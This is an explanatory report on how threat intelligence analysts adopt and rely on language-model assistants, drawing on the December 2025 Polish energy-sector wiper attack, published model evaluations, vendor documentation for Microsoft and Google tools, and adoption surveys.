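# How threat intelligence analysts adopt and rely on language-model assistants

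## What threat intelligence analysts do and what it means to rely on a tool

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is analysed information about attackers, their methods and their targets, which organisations use to decide how to defend their networks. The analysts who produce it work for security companies, government response teams, banks and other large organisations. They study malware, logs and other teams' reports, and write up who is attacking whom and how. Many now do part of this work with a language-model assistant, either a general one such as ChatGPT or one built into a security product, such as Microsoft Security Copilot or Gemini in Google Threat Intelligence. An assistant can save hours of reading, but it can also write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, which matters because other organisations act on what analysts publish.

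### One intrusion, from evidence to report

On 29 December 2025, attackers tried to wreck computers and control equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, described its investigation in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. ESET, a security company whose software was running at a Polish energy company the attackers hit, published its own analysis. Together, the two reports cover the usual stages of threat intelligence work, and an analyst could use an assistant at any of them.

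Analysts begin by collecting traces. At the heat and power plant, CERT Polska examined Windows event logs, firewall records and alerts from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches individual computers for suspicious behaviour. ESET recovered three versions of a file-destroying program, or wiper, that it named DynoWiper. The build times inside the files suggested that the attackers had rebuilt it twice on the day of the attack, after earlier attempts failed. Analysts extract indicators of compromise from this material, which are technical traces that other defenders can search for. ESET published seven file hashes (fingerprints that identify a file) and one server address. The server belonged to a children's programming school in Vladivostok, and ESET thinks the attackers had probably broken into it. Blocking the address is useful to defenders, but the address is poor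 evidence of who the attackers were.

An assistant can do a first pass at extracting malicious indicators from logs. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) gave three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM 5.2) the raw logs of 45 malware samples run in an isolated machine and asked for the indicators. The models found 25% to 31% of the 1,472 indicators that human analysts had labelled. Of the items the models reported, 51% to 78% were correct, compared with 41% for a simple rule that listed every item the malware had created or changed. The models tended to pick things that looked malicious and miss ordinary-looking file paths. Each model had to read a whole log at once, and Vasan and colleagues expect better results from splitting the job into smaller steps.

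Next, analysts map the attackers' behaviour to shared terms for tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), usually those in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that numbers each technique. ESET listed 13 techniques, including overwriting disk contents (T1561.001) and copying login credentials out of memory (T1003.001). The models in Vasan and colleagues' tests did better at this step. They scored 0.71 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 means every technique found and none invented, while a widely used library of detection rules scored 0.16. The models' typical mistake was to name a technique that the log didn't support.

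Analysts then compare the attack with those of known groups. ESET compared DynoWiper with ZOV, a wiper it had found in Ukraine and attributes with high confidence to Sandworm, a group that analysts commonly tie to Russian military intelligence. Both wipers skip certain directories and treat small files differently from large ones. The attackers also spread both across networks with scripts that did much the same thing, though the code itself was not very similar.

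Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives very little weight to resemblances in techniques that many groups share, such as targeted phishing, and not much to matching server addresses, which attackers change often. In its case study of a malware family called Bookworm, a stronger clue was an identical folder path that a developer had accidentally left inside two different malicious programs. An assistant can supply a group's name within seconds of receiving the first log, whereas Unit 42 starts by tracking related events as an unnamed cluster. It normally watches the cluster for at least six months before it treats the events as the work of one temporary group, and it names the group only after that.

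ESET attributed DynoWiper to Sandworm with medium confidence, and it also published evidence against the attribution: Sandworm had usually acted covertly in Poland. It limited the claim to the wiping, since it had not seen how the attackers first got in and another group might have done that part. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* reports that CERT Polska instead matched the attackers' servers and routers to a group called Static Tundra, and judged the wiper's likeness to Sandworm's tools too weak for a firm attribution. Analysts link Static Tundra to the FSB, a separate Russian intelligence service. The Hacker News (2026) noted that Dragos, an industrial security firm, had also differed from CERT Polska, with moderate confidence. Capable teams with overlapping evidence thus named different groups, though ESET's caveat means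 both could be partly right. In a case like this, analysts have no established answer against which to check an assistant's suggested attribution.

Analysts also face constraints when they share their findings. According to SecurityWeek, the Polish team could describe the attackers' methods and point to a likely group, but had no authority to go further. Analysts must also remove details that identify victims and convert their findings into the formats that sharing platforms accept. Vasan and colleagues tested models on both tasks. They planted 92 identifying details in incident reports. When told to put privacy first, the models missed at most three, although GPT-5.5 also deleted 50 harmless values. When told to keep the reports useful, they missed between three and ten. The models also produced valid machine-readable files, but these included many connections that the findings didn't support.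 GLM 5.2 produced 73 links, of which 38 were correct.

A finished report can turn out to be incomplete. In August 2026, after more than three months of further investigation, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed an attack on a second heat and power plant and said the whole incident was considerably more complex than it had first believed.

### Threat intelligence and alert handling

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. A SOC analyst has to decide whether an alert is real and what to do about it in the next few minutes or hours. A threat intelligence analyst tries to work out which events are related, who is behind them and what other organisations should look out for.

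The Polish plant provides an example of both SOC work and intelligence work. Months before the wiper attack, the EDR software flagged a probable attempt to steal credentials from memory, and handling that alert is SOC work. After the attack, CERT Polska did intelligence work, using many of the same logs to investigate whether the spring and summer intruders were the same people as the December intruders. It could not fully confirm that they were, but their interest in industrial control systems suggested a single actor operating over a long period.

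Threat intelligence and SOC work overlap in people as well as data. The 18 practitioners whom Vasan and colleagues surveyed all routinely produced and shared CTI, and some of them were SOC analysts. Most research on how security staff rely on language models has studied SOCs. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), for example, covers SOC practitioners' views of the tools and their risks. Findings about summarising logs or extracting indicators probably carry over to threat intelligence fairly well, but findings about attribution probably carry over less well. A SOC analyst often learns within days whether an alert was real, and so gets some practice at noticing when the assistant is wrong, whereas a threat intelligence analyst who names the wrong group may never find out.

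### Trust, reliance and two biases

Trust is an analyst's belief that a tool's output is sound, while reliance is acting on that output, whether or not the analyst believes it. An analyst can say in a survey that they doubt the assistant's ATT&CK mappings and still paste them into a report due in an hour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings don't show whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. One reason, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), is that people also rely on a tool to save time or reduce their workload.

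Verification means checking output against another source, and a check can fail. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, therefore separate attempted from successful verification. Suppose an assistant lists the Vladivostok server as the attackers' own property. An analyst who checks this by looking up the server and finds a Russian organisation becomes more confident in the wrong conclusion. The analyst would discover the error only by also learning that the organisation teaches children to program.

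Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. It can lead an analyst to act on wrong advice, for instance by publishing the hash of PowerShell, a standard Windows component, because the assistant marked it as malicious. It can also lead an analyst to miss what the assistant missed, such as the theft of a password database that the assistant left out of its summary of a server's logs. Such omissions deserve at least as much attention as wrong advice when models find under a third of the indicators in a log, as in Vasan and colleagues' test.

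The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that evidence of automation bias with AI tools has accumulated in medical diagnosis and other tasks. The bias's size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. Annotating data is very different from investigating an intrusion, but the finding about effort is worrying for threat intelligence analysts, who can have to reopen thousands of log entries to check one claim.

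Anchoring means adjusting too little from the first answer you see. For example, if an assistant suggests that Sandworm carried out an attack and an anchored analyst then finds servers that match Static Tundra, the analyst's confidence in Sandworm will drop less than it should.

### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance, in the strict sense, is accepting wrong output that reasonable checking would have caught. Researchers usually count something simpler. Three measures cover most of what a study can report:

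- Over-reliance = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ wrong suggestions shown
- Under-reliance = right suggestions rejected ÷ right suggestions shown
- Effect of advice = error rate with wrong advice − error rate with no advice

The over-reliance ratio is flawed because an analyst can accept a wrong suggestion that made no difference to their answer. In each of two invented cases, 100 analysts work alone, and another 100 of similar skill see the same wrong group name from an assistant.

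| | Clear evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong with no advice | 10 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Wrong with wrong advice (all accepted the suggestion) | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 40% |
| Effect of advice | 30 points | 2 points |

Over-reliance is the same in both columns. In the first case, the assistant misled about 30 in 100 analysts. In the second, nearly all of those who got it wrong would have done so unaided, because the evidence was misleading. Under-reliance also depends on the difficulty of the case, since people reject right answers more often when a case is confusing. Only the effect of advice subtracts the errors caused by the difficulty of the task, and only if the two groups of analysts are comparable and work on the same cases. It also captures omissions. When an assistant leaves something out, analysts have no suggestion to accept, so the over-reliance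 ratio doesn't count the error, but a researcher can still compare how often analysts miss the item with and without the incomplete summary.

Many experiments measure influence by asking people for an answer, showing them advice and letting them revise. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of their 22 studies. It shows who changed their mind, but it also makes people think the problem through before they see the advice, which an analyst who opens the assistant first does not do. Studies also define "over-reliance" differently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only people who abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, whereas the older convention also counts people who were wrong from the start, so two studies can report different rates for identical behaviour. Language models make reliance harder to measure because, as Ibrahim and colleagues stress, an answer may be partly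 right and users may keep some of it. For example, an analyst who accepts ten of the thirteen techniques an assistant lists has made a separate decision about each one.

Each kind of evidence about reliance covers only part of it. Surveys record stated trust and reported use, which are a weak guide to behaviour. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found a language-model search tool more satisfying even when their decisions with it were less accurate. Interviews can reveal why analysts check some outputs and accept others unchecked, as far as the analysts know. Usage logs show what people asked, what they copied and whether they opened the cited sources, but rarely what they would have concluded unaided or whether the output was correct. A team's account of its own workflow shows which checks it says it has set up, but not how often they catch anything. Only a controlled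 experiment with known errors and a no-advice group can measure the effect of advice directly, and experiments rarely recruit the relevant people. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay users or crowd workers.

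## What the deployed tools do, according to their documentation

Microsoft and Google both sell assistants for threat intelligence work. Their manuals show fairly well what an analyst sees, including whether an answer comes with sources and what the analyst would have to open to check it. But manuals describe intended use, and they can't show whether anyone opens the sources. They also go out of date quickly. Google's *Release Notes* list changes to its assistant in every month from June to November 2026.

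### Microsoft's briefing agent

An agent is a language-model system that plans and carries out several steps itself. Microsoft's Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent writes a report on the threats most relevant to one organisation. Microsoft says that analysts can take hours or days to prepare such a briefing and that the agent takes minutes.

The agent combines Microsoft's threat intelligence with the customer's own data. Microsoft's material includes articles and profiles of attackers and their tools (Browning, 2025, *Introducing the Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent*). The customer's data includes the list of vulnerabilities (exploitable software flaws) that Defender, Microsoft's security suite, has found on the customer's computers. If the customer also uses Microsoft's tool for scanning internet-facing systems, the agent can add those results.

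To set up the agent, an administrator connects an account with permission to read this data, then chooses how many vulnerabilities to research, how many days to look back, which region and industry to cover, and where to email the result. The agent now runs every seven days by default, up from every 24 hours at launch, and analysts can also run it on demand. During a run, the agent chooses each step based on the result of the previous one, so the steps can differ between runs. If a threat appears in one briefing but not the next, the threat may have receded, or the agent may have taken different steps.

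The finished briefing summarises recent campaigns by the attackers the agent rates as riskiest. A technical part covers the most serious vulnerabilities, whether attackers are exploiting them, which of the organisation's machines have them and how to fix them. Writing this briefing is a narrower job than investigating an intrusion like the one in Poland, and a mistake in it is more likely to lead a team to work on the wrong patch than to blame the wrong country.

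The briefing can go to one person or to a distribution list. Browning presents delivery straight to the inbox of a chief information security officer (CISO) as one of the agent's benefits. Microsoft's setup instructions include no step at which an analyst approves the text first, though a team can add one by sending the briefing to an analyst, who then forwards it. Microsoft tells customers to review an agent's decisions before acting on its output. When the briefing goes directly to a CISO, the CISO has to do that review, and probably has less time and less technical knowledge than an analyst.

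Microsoft also states that none of its first six Security Copilot agents, including this one, takes an action that can't be undone. That seems right for an agent that changes the status of an alert, since an analyst can change it back. The claim is less convincing for an agent that emails executives, because they may act on a briefing before anyone corrects it.

A setup error can also produce a misleading briefing. If the administrator forgets to give the agent access to a group of devices, the section on the organisation's exposure may read "not available" or show zero results. "Not available" shows that data is missing, but a CISO could easily take zero results to mean that the organisation isn't exposed.

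An analyst who wants to check a briefing can open a map of the agent's run. Each point on the map shows the title of the skill the agent used, such as "SummarizeFindingAgent", along with its status, duration and time. Microsoft acknowledges that the map doesn't explain in depth what the agent did at each point, and suggests that users infer this from the titles. An analyst can therefore spot a failed step, but can't tell from the map which report the agent misread or why it left a threat out, and would have to repeat much of the research to catch those errors.

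### Security Copilot's chat and the Security Analyst Agent

The briefing agent is part of Security Copilot, which also includes a chat assistant. In Defender, the chat appears beside the threat intelligence pages and offers ready-made prompts for summarising recent threats, ranking them by the organisation's exposure, and asking about attackers who target a particular industry. Microsoft says answers typically link to its own articles and attacker profiles. Analysts can also run promptbooks, which are fixed sequences of prompts. Microsoft supplies one that profiles a known threat actor and another that extracts indicators from an outside article and writes queries to hunt for them.

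The assistant displays a log of its intermediate steps as it works. Microsoft encourages users to check this log and the sources, and warns that over-reliance could lead to missed threats or wrong conclusions about an incident. Defender makes checking a little harder than it should be, because the chat restarts whenever an analyst moves between threat intelligence pages, for example from a report on a campaign to the profile of the group behind it. The analyst has to go to a separate portal to get the old conversation back.

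Defender also writes a summary when an analyst opens an incident, which is a group of related alerts. The summary covers up to 100 alerts, and Microsoft lists the names of threat actors among its contents. An analyst can therefore read that a particular group was involved before looking at any log entries, which is the order most likely to cause anchoring. *Security Copilot for SOC* (cristinadagamah, 2025) describes a setting that lets administrators choose whether summaries are produced always, only on request, or depending on the severity of the incident. The post presents this as a way to fit summaries to a team's operational needs. Choosing "on request" would also let analysts form their own view first.

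The Security Analyst Agent, which Microsoft still labels as prerelease, analyses an organisation's own security data. This is closer to the collection stage of intelligence work than to attribution. If an analyst asks, for example, whether anyone gained extra privileges and then opened sensitive files, the agent retrieves the relevant logs with a query in KQL, Microsoft's language for searching security data, and analyses them in Python. Microsoft says the agent's report comes with supporting evidence, the query, the agent's plan and a spreadsheet of all the users, devices or other items it analysed.

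These files make the Security Analyst Agent much easier to check than the briefing agent. A colleague can rerun the query, confirm that it covered the right dates, and see which logs the agent searched. The logs matter because the agent tries a second data source if the first is unavailable and the user hasn't specified one. Microsoft doesn't list the Python code among the files, so a mistake in the analysis would be harder to trace. People who can't write queries are also the least likely to notice a bad one, and Microsoft promotes the agent as a way to do advanced analysis without writing them.

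### Google's assistant

Google Threat Intelligence is a subscription service that combines malware files from VirusTotal, findings from Mandiant's incident investigations and research by Google's own analysts. Its assistant, which Google calls Agentic, runs on the Gemini 3 model.

The assistant does some ordinary summarising. Its "Brief" button summarises an indicator or an attacker. *Operationalizing Google Agentic Threat Intelligence* (Brubaker and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes an analyst who requests an executive briefing on a group called Volt Typhoon, has the assistant translate it into Spanish for a regional team, and then asks for slides on how to defend against the group. Both authors work for Google, and the examples are product demonstrations.

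The assistant also writes search queries. In another example, an analyst wants files linked to the group FIN11 that have at least five detections and over 1,000 submissions. The assistant writes the query, runs it and counts the file types in the results. An analyst who knows the search language can check such a query in seconds by reading its conditions. Checking a summary takes much longer because the analyst has to read the reports it summarizes.

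For harder questions, the assistant outlines a plan, chooses tools and builds an answer from what they return. A specialised malware agent handles questions about suspicious files. It can run a file in an isolated machine and, for known malware families, extract hidden settings such as server addresses and campaign numbers. Brubaker and Kapellmann Zafra describe an investigation that starts with a file hash. The agent identifies the file as Qakbot, a known malware family, extracts its settings and explains how the malware gets around a Windows security prompt. The analyst then asks which threat actor was responsible for the campaign and whom that actor usually attacks.

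In that conversation, the assistant gets from a file to a named attacker in a few questions, mostly by looking up attributions that human analysts have already made. Unit 42 takes months to name a group, but comparing the two is not entirely fair because the assistant relies on earlier work. Google's *Agentic Platform*, the main guide to the assistant, says that the malware agent identifies associated threat actors when the report on the file documents them. The reliability of the answer therefore depends on the record the assistant retrieves. For example, an assistant asked about the wiper used in Poland could answer Sandworm if it retrieved ESET's analysis and Static Tundra if it retrieved CERT Polska's.

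The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search first finds relevant documents and the model then writes its answer from them. Its answers therefore depend heavily on what it retrieves. According to Google's *Agentic User Guide*, the assistant prioritizes Google's curated intelligence, adds outside reports that Google has already filtered, and sometimes runs a Google search. Analysts can specify which data they want by including "curated" or "osint" (open-source intelligence) in a prompt.

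Google lets analysts check more than Microsoft's briefing agent does. A panel lists the sources for each answer and separates those in Google's database from those on the wider web. Analysts can also expand the plan and see the raw data that each tool returned, so they can compare a doubtful sentence with the record it came from without repeating the search. According to Google's documentation, links to the original documents appear at the end of the response. If the links aren't tied to individual sentences, the analyst has to work out which document supports which claim.

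The *Agentic Platform* guide says that a source backs every piece of information in the final answer. It also says that the assistant may produce inaccurate information and that users should double-check anything critical. Both statements can be true, because an assistant can cite a real report for a claim that the report doesn't make. Google also advises users to ask the assistant for its reasoning when an output seems wrong. This is sensible, but it doesn't help with errors that seem correct, which are the most dangerous. The explanation also comes from the same model that made the mistake, so the raw tool results are a better check.

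The way analysts share conversations could also affect how well teams review the assistant's answers. An analyst can send a colleague a copy of a conversation to continue. This is convenient for handing over work but poor for getting a second opinion, because the colleague and the assistant both start with the first analyst's questions and the assistant's first answer. Google recommends opening a new conversation for a new topic so that earlier context doesn't influence the answers. A reviewer who opened one would also get a more independent result.

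Google also deletes conversations after 30 days without activity. CERT Polska was still revising its account of the Polish attacks months after they happened. An analyst who returned to an attribution that late might find the assistant's reasoning gone, unless someone had exported it or kept the conversation active.

### Scheduled reports from Google

In August 2026, Google released a public preview of Flows, which run the assistant on a schedule. A user chains together up to 20 saved searches, prompts and emails. One example in Google's *Agentic Flows & API, and Threat Actor Naming Updates* (2026) is a digest of attacks on a particular sector, sent to security leadership every morning.

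As with Microsoft's briefing agent, nobody has to read the digest before it goes out. Google's *Flows* guide lists no approval step among the actions a user can add. Teams can work more safely by storing the result for an analyst to read instead of emailing it, or by emailing the results of a saved search directly, without a language model. After the executives have received a digest, the flow's owner can open the full session behind it, including the data from each tool, which makes errors easier to trace than in Microsoft's agent.

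The same August release lets other security software call the assistant automatically. In Google's example, the software adds the assistant's findings to an alert about an unknown file or address before an analyst begins to review it. This saves the analyst several searches. As with Defender's automatic summaries, the analyst also sees the machine's interpretation first.

### Confidence and attacker names

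Google grades the attributions in its database by confidence. Google's *Suspected Attribution* guide defines three labels for activity linked to a named group:

- **Mandiant Confirmed:** full confidence
- **Mandiant Suspected:** moderate or high confidence
- **Possible Association:** low confidence, which may rest on a single overlap or on techniques that many attackers use

Neither of Google's guides to the assistant explains whether it repeats these labels when it names a group. If it drops them, an analyst could state that a group was responsible when the label marked only a possible association. Analysts can guard against this by asking for the label or looking up the group in the database. Google's *Threat Actors* guide says each entry lists the groups that Google's analysts have confirmed are the same separately from those they only suspect are the same.

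The label records how confident Google's analysts are that a past set of activity belongs to a group. An analyst with a new intrusion also needs to know how well the new evidence matches that activity. For example, Google may be fully confident that a group once used a certain server, but if the same address turns up in an organization's logs two years later, someone else may be using it. An assistant that reported "confirmed" would mislead the analyst, even though it quoted a correct label.

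Microsoft's descriptions of its briefings, chat and incident summaries mention threat actors but no comparable confidence scale. Its general warning that output may be inaccurate applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help an analyst tell a well-supported attribution from a weak one.

Since August 2026, Google has also been replacing numbered threat group names such as APT44 with two-word names in which the second word gives the group's origin, motivation or type of activity. RELIC stands for Russia, NEPTUNE for North Korea and COMET for cybercriminals. The new names are easier to remember, and the old ones remain searchable. But an assistant that suggests a name ending in RELIC also suggests a link to Russia, even if the analyst asked only which group's malware a file resembled.

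The table compares what the vendors document for their main tools.

| | Microsoft briefing agent | Security Copilot chat | Security Analyst Agent | Google Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Links to vulnerable machines; citations of reports not detailed | Links to Microsoft articles and profiles | Evidence from the organisation's own data | Links, with Google and web sources listed separately |
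| Confidence in attributions | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Labels in the database; use in answers not documented |
| Names threat actors | Yes | Yes | Not a documented function | Yes |
| Steps shown | Titles, status and times | Log of intermediate steps | Plan and data query | Plan, tool calls and raw results |
| Warning to check output | Yes | Yes | Yes, for Security Copilot as a whole | Yes |

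All four tools come with a warning, so the warnings don't help a buyer choose between them. The rows on sources and steps show the differences that affect an analyst's workload.

### General-purpose chatbots and reference databases

An analyst without either subscription can ask a general-purpose chatbot, such as Microsoft's consumer Copilot. Microsoft says that when Copilot bases an answer on the web, it lists links to the websites below the text. It draws on high-ranking web content, which for a major attack may mean news stories rather than the original technical analysis. Five links can then look like independent sources when they all repeat one company's attribution. A chatbot that searches only the public web has no access to the organisation's logs or a vendor's private intelligence unless the analyst supplies them.

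Giving incident evidence to an assistant can be a problem, even with the specialised products, because the evidence often identifies the victim. Google says it doesn't share customers' prompts or use them to train AI systems, but it still tells users not to submit personal or sensitive information. An analyst who follows that instruction has to remove such information from the evidence before asking about it, which takes up some of the time the assistant saves.

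Some vendors also offer reference databases that analysts can consult without querying an assistant. Recorded Future's *Threat Actor Cards* summarise what the company knows about each group and update as it collects more. The company suggests using them as a starting point for identifying an attacker. Analysts choose when to look up a group, possibly after examining the evidence, whereas some incident summaries appear automatically.

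### Availability and cost

Security Copilot customers pay for computing capacity, which prompts and agents use up. In November 2025, Microsoft began including Security Copilot in Microsoft 365 E5, a package of office and security software, starting with E5 customers who already used the assistant. It said the remaining E5 customers would follow over the coming months. The briefing agent works best for organisations that also run Microsoft's endpoint protection and its scanner for internet-facing systems, so a team that uses another company's security software would get less from it.

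Google (2026) made Agentic generally available in February to customers on its Enterprise and Enterprise Plus plans. Those customers can ask unlimited questions, but uploading a file for analysis counts against a separate allowance. The limit on flows depends on the plan. An organisation with legal or compliance concerns can switch off all the AI tools for its users.

The two pricing models could affect how much analysts check the assistants' answers. Asking a follow-up question to test an answer uses some of a Security Copilot customer's capacity, while a Google customer can ask it at no extra charge. However, Microsoft stores incident summaries for up to a week and shows them again without using more capacity, as long as the incident hasn't changed. Bundling also makes adoption harder to measure. An E5 customer may have Security Copilot without choosing to buy it, so the number of organisations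 with access could be far higher than the number whose analysts use it.

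## Surveys of use and stated trust

Several organisations have asked security staff whether they use AI. The share who say they use it for threat intelligence ranges from about one in six to nearly everyone. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in whom the surveyors asked and what they counted as use.

### How many teams use AI

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, runs a yearly survey of people who work in cyber threat intelligence (CTI). *SANS 2025 CTI Survey* (Brown and Sfakianakis, 2025) reported on 489 responses. The largest groups were CTI analysts (101) and threat researchers (93). More than a third of organisations used AI in some part of their threat intelligence work.

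SANS Institute's *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) reports that 45% of organisations in the next survey used AI. SOCRadar's *2026 SANS CTI Survey Report* (2026) adds that another 32% planned to. The survey had 401 respondents, who answered between November 2025 and January 2026. Seven security companies sponsored it: Broadcom, ESET, Flare, Intel 471, SOCRadar, ThreatConnect and Wiz.

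Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, reports much higher numbers. For *The State of AI + Automation in Threat Intelligence* (2025), the company and the research firm UserEvidence surveyed more than 520 security executives and analysts, about 75% of whom were actively using AI and automation. In November 2026 the company published a survey of 768 cybersecurity professionals, 98% of whom used AI in threat intelligence. *AI embedded in cyber threat intelligence, survey finds* (Shilovsky, 2026) gives the results but not the wording of the questions or how the company found its respondents.

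The lowest figure comes from academics. Vasan and colleagues asked 18 practitioners at five organisations for their main ways of analysing logs to produce threat intelligence, allowing multiple answers. Fifteen chose scripts that parse the data, 13 chose manual analysis, five chose machine learning and three chose language models. Even if the 18 had been picked at random, so small a sample would be compatible with a true share for language models of about 6% to 39%.

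Flashpoint, another threat intelligence company, asked more narrowly about AI agents in October 2026. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported that 25% of teams were using them, 20% were running a pilot, 35% were considering them for the next one to two years and 20% had no plans. It gives no sample size and describes the respondents as cybersecurity teams, while *Threat intelligence teams turn to agentic AI as cyberthreats accelerate* (Gibson, 2026) describes Flashpoint's report as a study of enterprise threat intelligence teams. TechIntelPro reported that 78% of respondents to a survey by Cyware, which sells threat intelligence software, thought AI had improved threat intelligence operations "to some degree", which could include very small improvements.

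| Survey | Respondents | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Sfakianakis, 2025 | 489, mostly in threat intelligence and security roles | Organisations using AI in any part of threat intelligence | Over a third |
| Recorded Future, 2025 | 520+ security executives and analysts | Active use of AI and automation | About 75% |
| SANS Institute, collected to January 2026 | 401 security professionals | Organisations using AI in threat intelligence | 45% |
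| Vasan and colleagues, 2026 | 18 people who produce threat intelligence | Language models as a main way of analysing logs | 3 of 18 |
| Palmer on Flashpoint, October 2026 | Number not reported | Teams using agents | 25% |
| Shilovsky on Recorded Future, November 2026 | 768 security professionals | Professionals using AI in threat intelligence | 98% |

### Why the figures differ

Adoption surely grew during 2026, but that can't account for most of the difference between 45% and 98%. The same gap existed in 2025, when Recorded Future reported about twice the rate that SANS did.

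How each survey defines AI matters more. Security products used machine learning to score and sort data long before language models, and a question about "AI" covers both. Vasan and colleagues listed the two separately. If they had asked their 18 practitioners about AI in general, between five and eight (28% to 44%) would presumably have said yes, depending on how many chose both options. That range is close to the SANS results. Flashpoint counted only agents, so an analyst who only pastes reports into ChatGPT would not have been included.

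Reported use also depends on the range of tasks covered. Vasan and colleagues asked only about the main methods for one task, turning logs into intelligence, so an analyst who occasionally used an assistant to polish a summary would have had no reason to mention it. Recorded Future's 98% covers any use of AI in threat intelligence. In that survey, 79% reported the most common single use, so the 98% must include many people who use AI for some tasks and not others.

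Figures for use can also include plans. The 2025 SANS survey asked in which phases organisations were "either using or planning to use AI", and how valuable they found it. The ratings for the analysis phase add up to 69%. If that is a share of all respondents, it is roughly double the share of organisations that were using AI at all, and quoting it as an adoption rate would greatly overstate use.

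Surveys that count organisations can report higher use than surveys that count analysts. If one of four analysts on a threat intelligence team uses an assistant, the organisation counts as a user, although only 25% of its analysts use one. Recorded Future's *New Report Sheds Light on the State of AI and Automation* found that larger organisations split fairly evenly between teams that had fully adopted AI and teams where some members used it by choice. It also found that some teams had generative AI tools but barely used them. Surveys of organisations can also understate use, since a manager may not know what analysts do in a browser tab.

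Recruitment may be the biggest factor, though the evidence for this is indirect. Recorded Future's *2025 State of Threat Intelligence* (2025) reports on a separate threat intelligence survey, also run with UserEvidence, in August 2025. All 615 respondents worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees, 83% were managers or executives, and 89% said their organisation paid for at least one threat intelligence vendor. Only 6% chose "creating finished intelligence reports" when asked how their organisation mainly used threat intelligence. These are largely people who buy and consume intelligence. If the company recruited similar people for its AI surveys, many of them would count as users because a product they had bought included AI features.

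The SANS surveys include more of the people who write the reports. They also cover smaller employers: 240 of the 489 respondents in 2025 worked at organisations with up to 1,000 staff. But size doesn't explain the gap in a simple way, because within Recorded Future's 2025 sample, companies with 1,000 to 5,000 employees were the most likely to use AI, at 87%. Seniority may not explain much either. In a separate SANS survey, 78% of practitioners and 76% of senior leaders answered yes to a question about using AI for cybersecurity.

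Finally, the sponsors have a commercial interest in the results. A company that offers AI features benefits if buyers believe that all their competitors already use them, and it can give that impression without inventing anything because it chooses the question, the sample and the headline. The incentive doesn't always favour a high number, though. Cyware's headline was that 77% saw an urgent need for "controlled" agents, and its chief product officer used the announcement to promote a product that offers control. Flashpoint's 25% suits a company whose customers are cautious. SANS also depends on vendor sponsorship, and SOCRadar ends its summary of the survey with a pitch for a product that connects language models to its platform.

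Summaries also introduce mistakes. SANS says that 57% of threat intelligence programmes do not track their maturity over time, whereas SOCRadar says that 57% do, so at least one of them is wrong.

The SANS figure is the best available starting point for estimating AI use among analysts who produce threat intelligence. It suggests that a little under half of organisations used AI in this work at the start of 2026, and the share is probably higher now. The 98% figure is more believable as the share of security professionals at large companies whose threat intelligence passes through a product that uses AI.

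### Use by task

In the 2026 SANS survey, the most common uses of AI were summarising data and writing reports (56%), parsing and extracting information (46%), and automating workflows (45%). Flare's *6 Key Findings from the SANS CTI Survey* also lists AI embedded in vendor products, at 42%.

Neither SANS's announcement nor the sponsors' summaries specify which organisations these percentages cover. They can't cover all organisations, because 56% is more than the 45% that use AI. If they cover only organisations that already use AI, about a quarter of all organisations use it for summaries and reports. If they also cover organisations that plan to use AI, the figure is about 43%, including some that only intend to use it this way.

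The most common use was different among Recorded Future's 2026 respondents. Shilovsky reported that 79% used AI to enrich, correlate or prioritise intelligence, 71% to summarise and draft reports, and 71% to generate detection rules or take action. That order makes sense for people who mostly receive intelligence and have to decide which parts are relevant to them.

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a survey that asked specifically about generative AI. The 536 respondents were IT and security professionals, all from organisations that were using AI or planning to. Their main roles were security managers, administrators and analysts, architects and SOC analysts, so the results describe security work in general. Of the respondents, 56% said their teams used generative AI to analyse logs, 51% to explain threats, 40% to write incident reports and 23% to hunt for threats.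 Microsoft Copilot was the most common tool for cybersecurity overall, at 53%, followed by ChatGPT at 42%.

Over half of these general security teams analyse logs with generative AI, yet only three of the 18 practitioners in Vasan and colleagues' study named language models as a main way to turn logs into threat intelligence. Differences in how the questions were worded explain some of this gap, but the tasks also differ. When an analyst asks a model what a strange log entry means, the answer is easy to check and stays inside the team, while a wrong indicator shared with other organisations can cause false alarms on all their networks.

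The practitioners would like more help than they get. Fifteen of the 18 saw a role for AI in filtering noisy logs, 14 in finding and removing private information before sharing, and 13 in mapping events to TTPs. These are largely the tasks they find hardest.

None of the task lists published with these surveys includes attribution. An analyst who asked an assistant which group was behind an attack might have ticked "explaining threats", "analysis" or "enrichment", depending on the survey. So the surveys don't show how often analysts use assistants for attribution, where anchoring is the greatest worry.

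### Comfort with autonomy

In Recorded Future's 2026 survey, 70% of respondents were comfortable giving AI some autonomy in routine tasks such as drafting reports and triaging alerts. The share fell to 58% for decisions about priorities and 56% for takedowns (getting malicious websites or accounts removed), which can take an innocent business offline if made by mistake.

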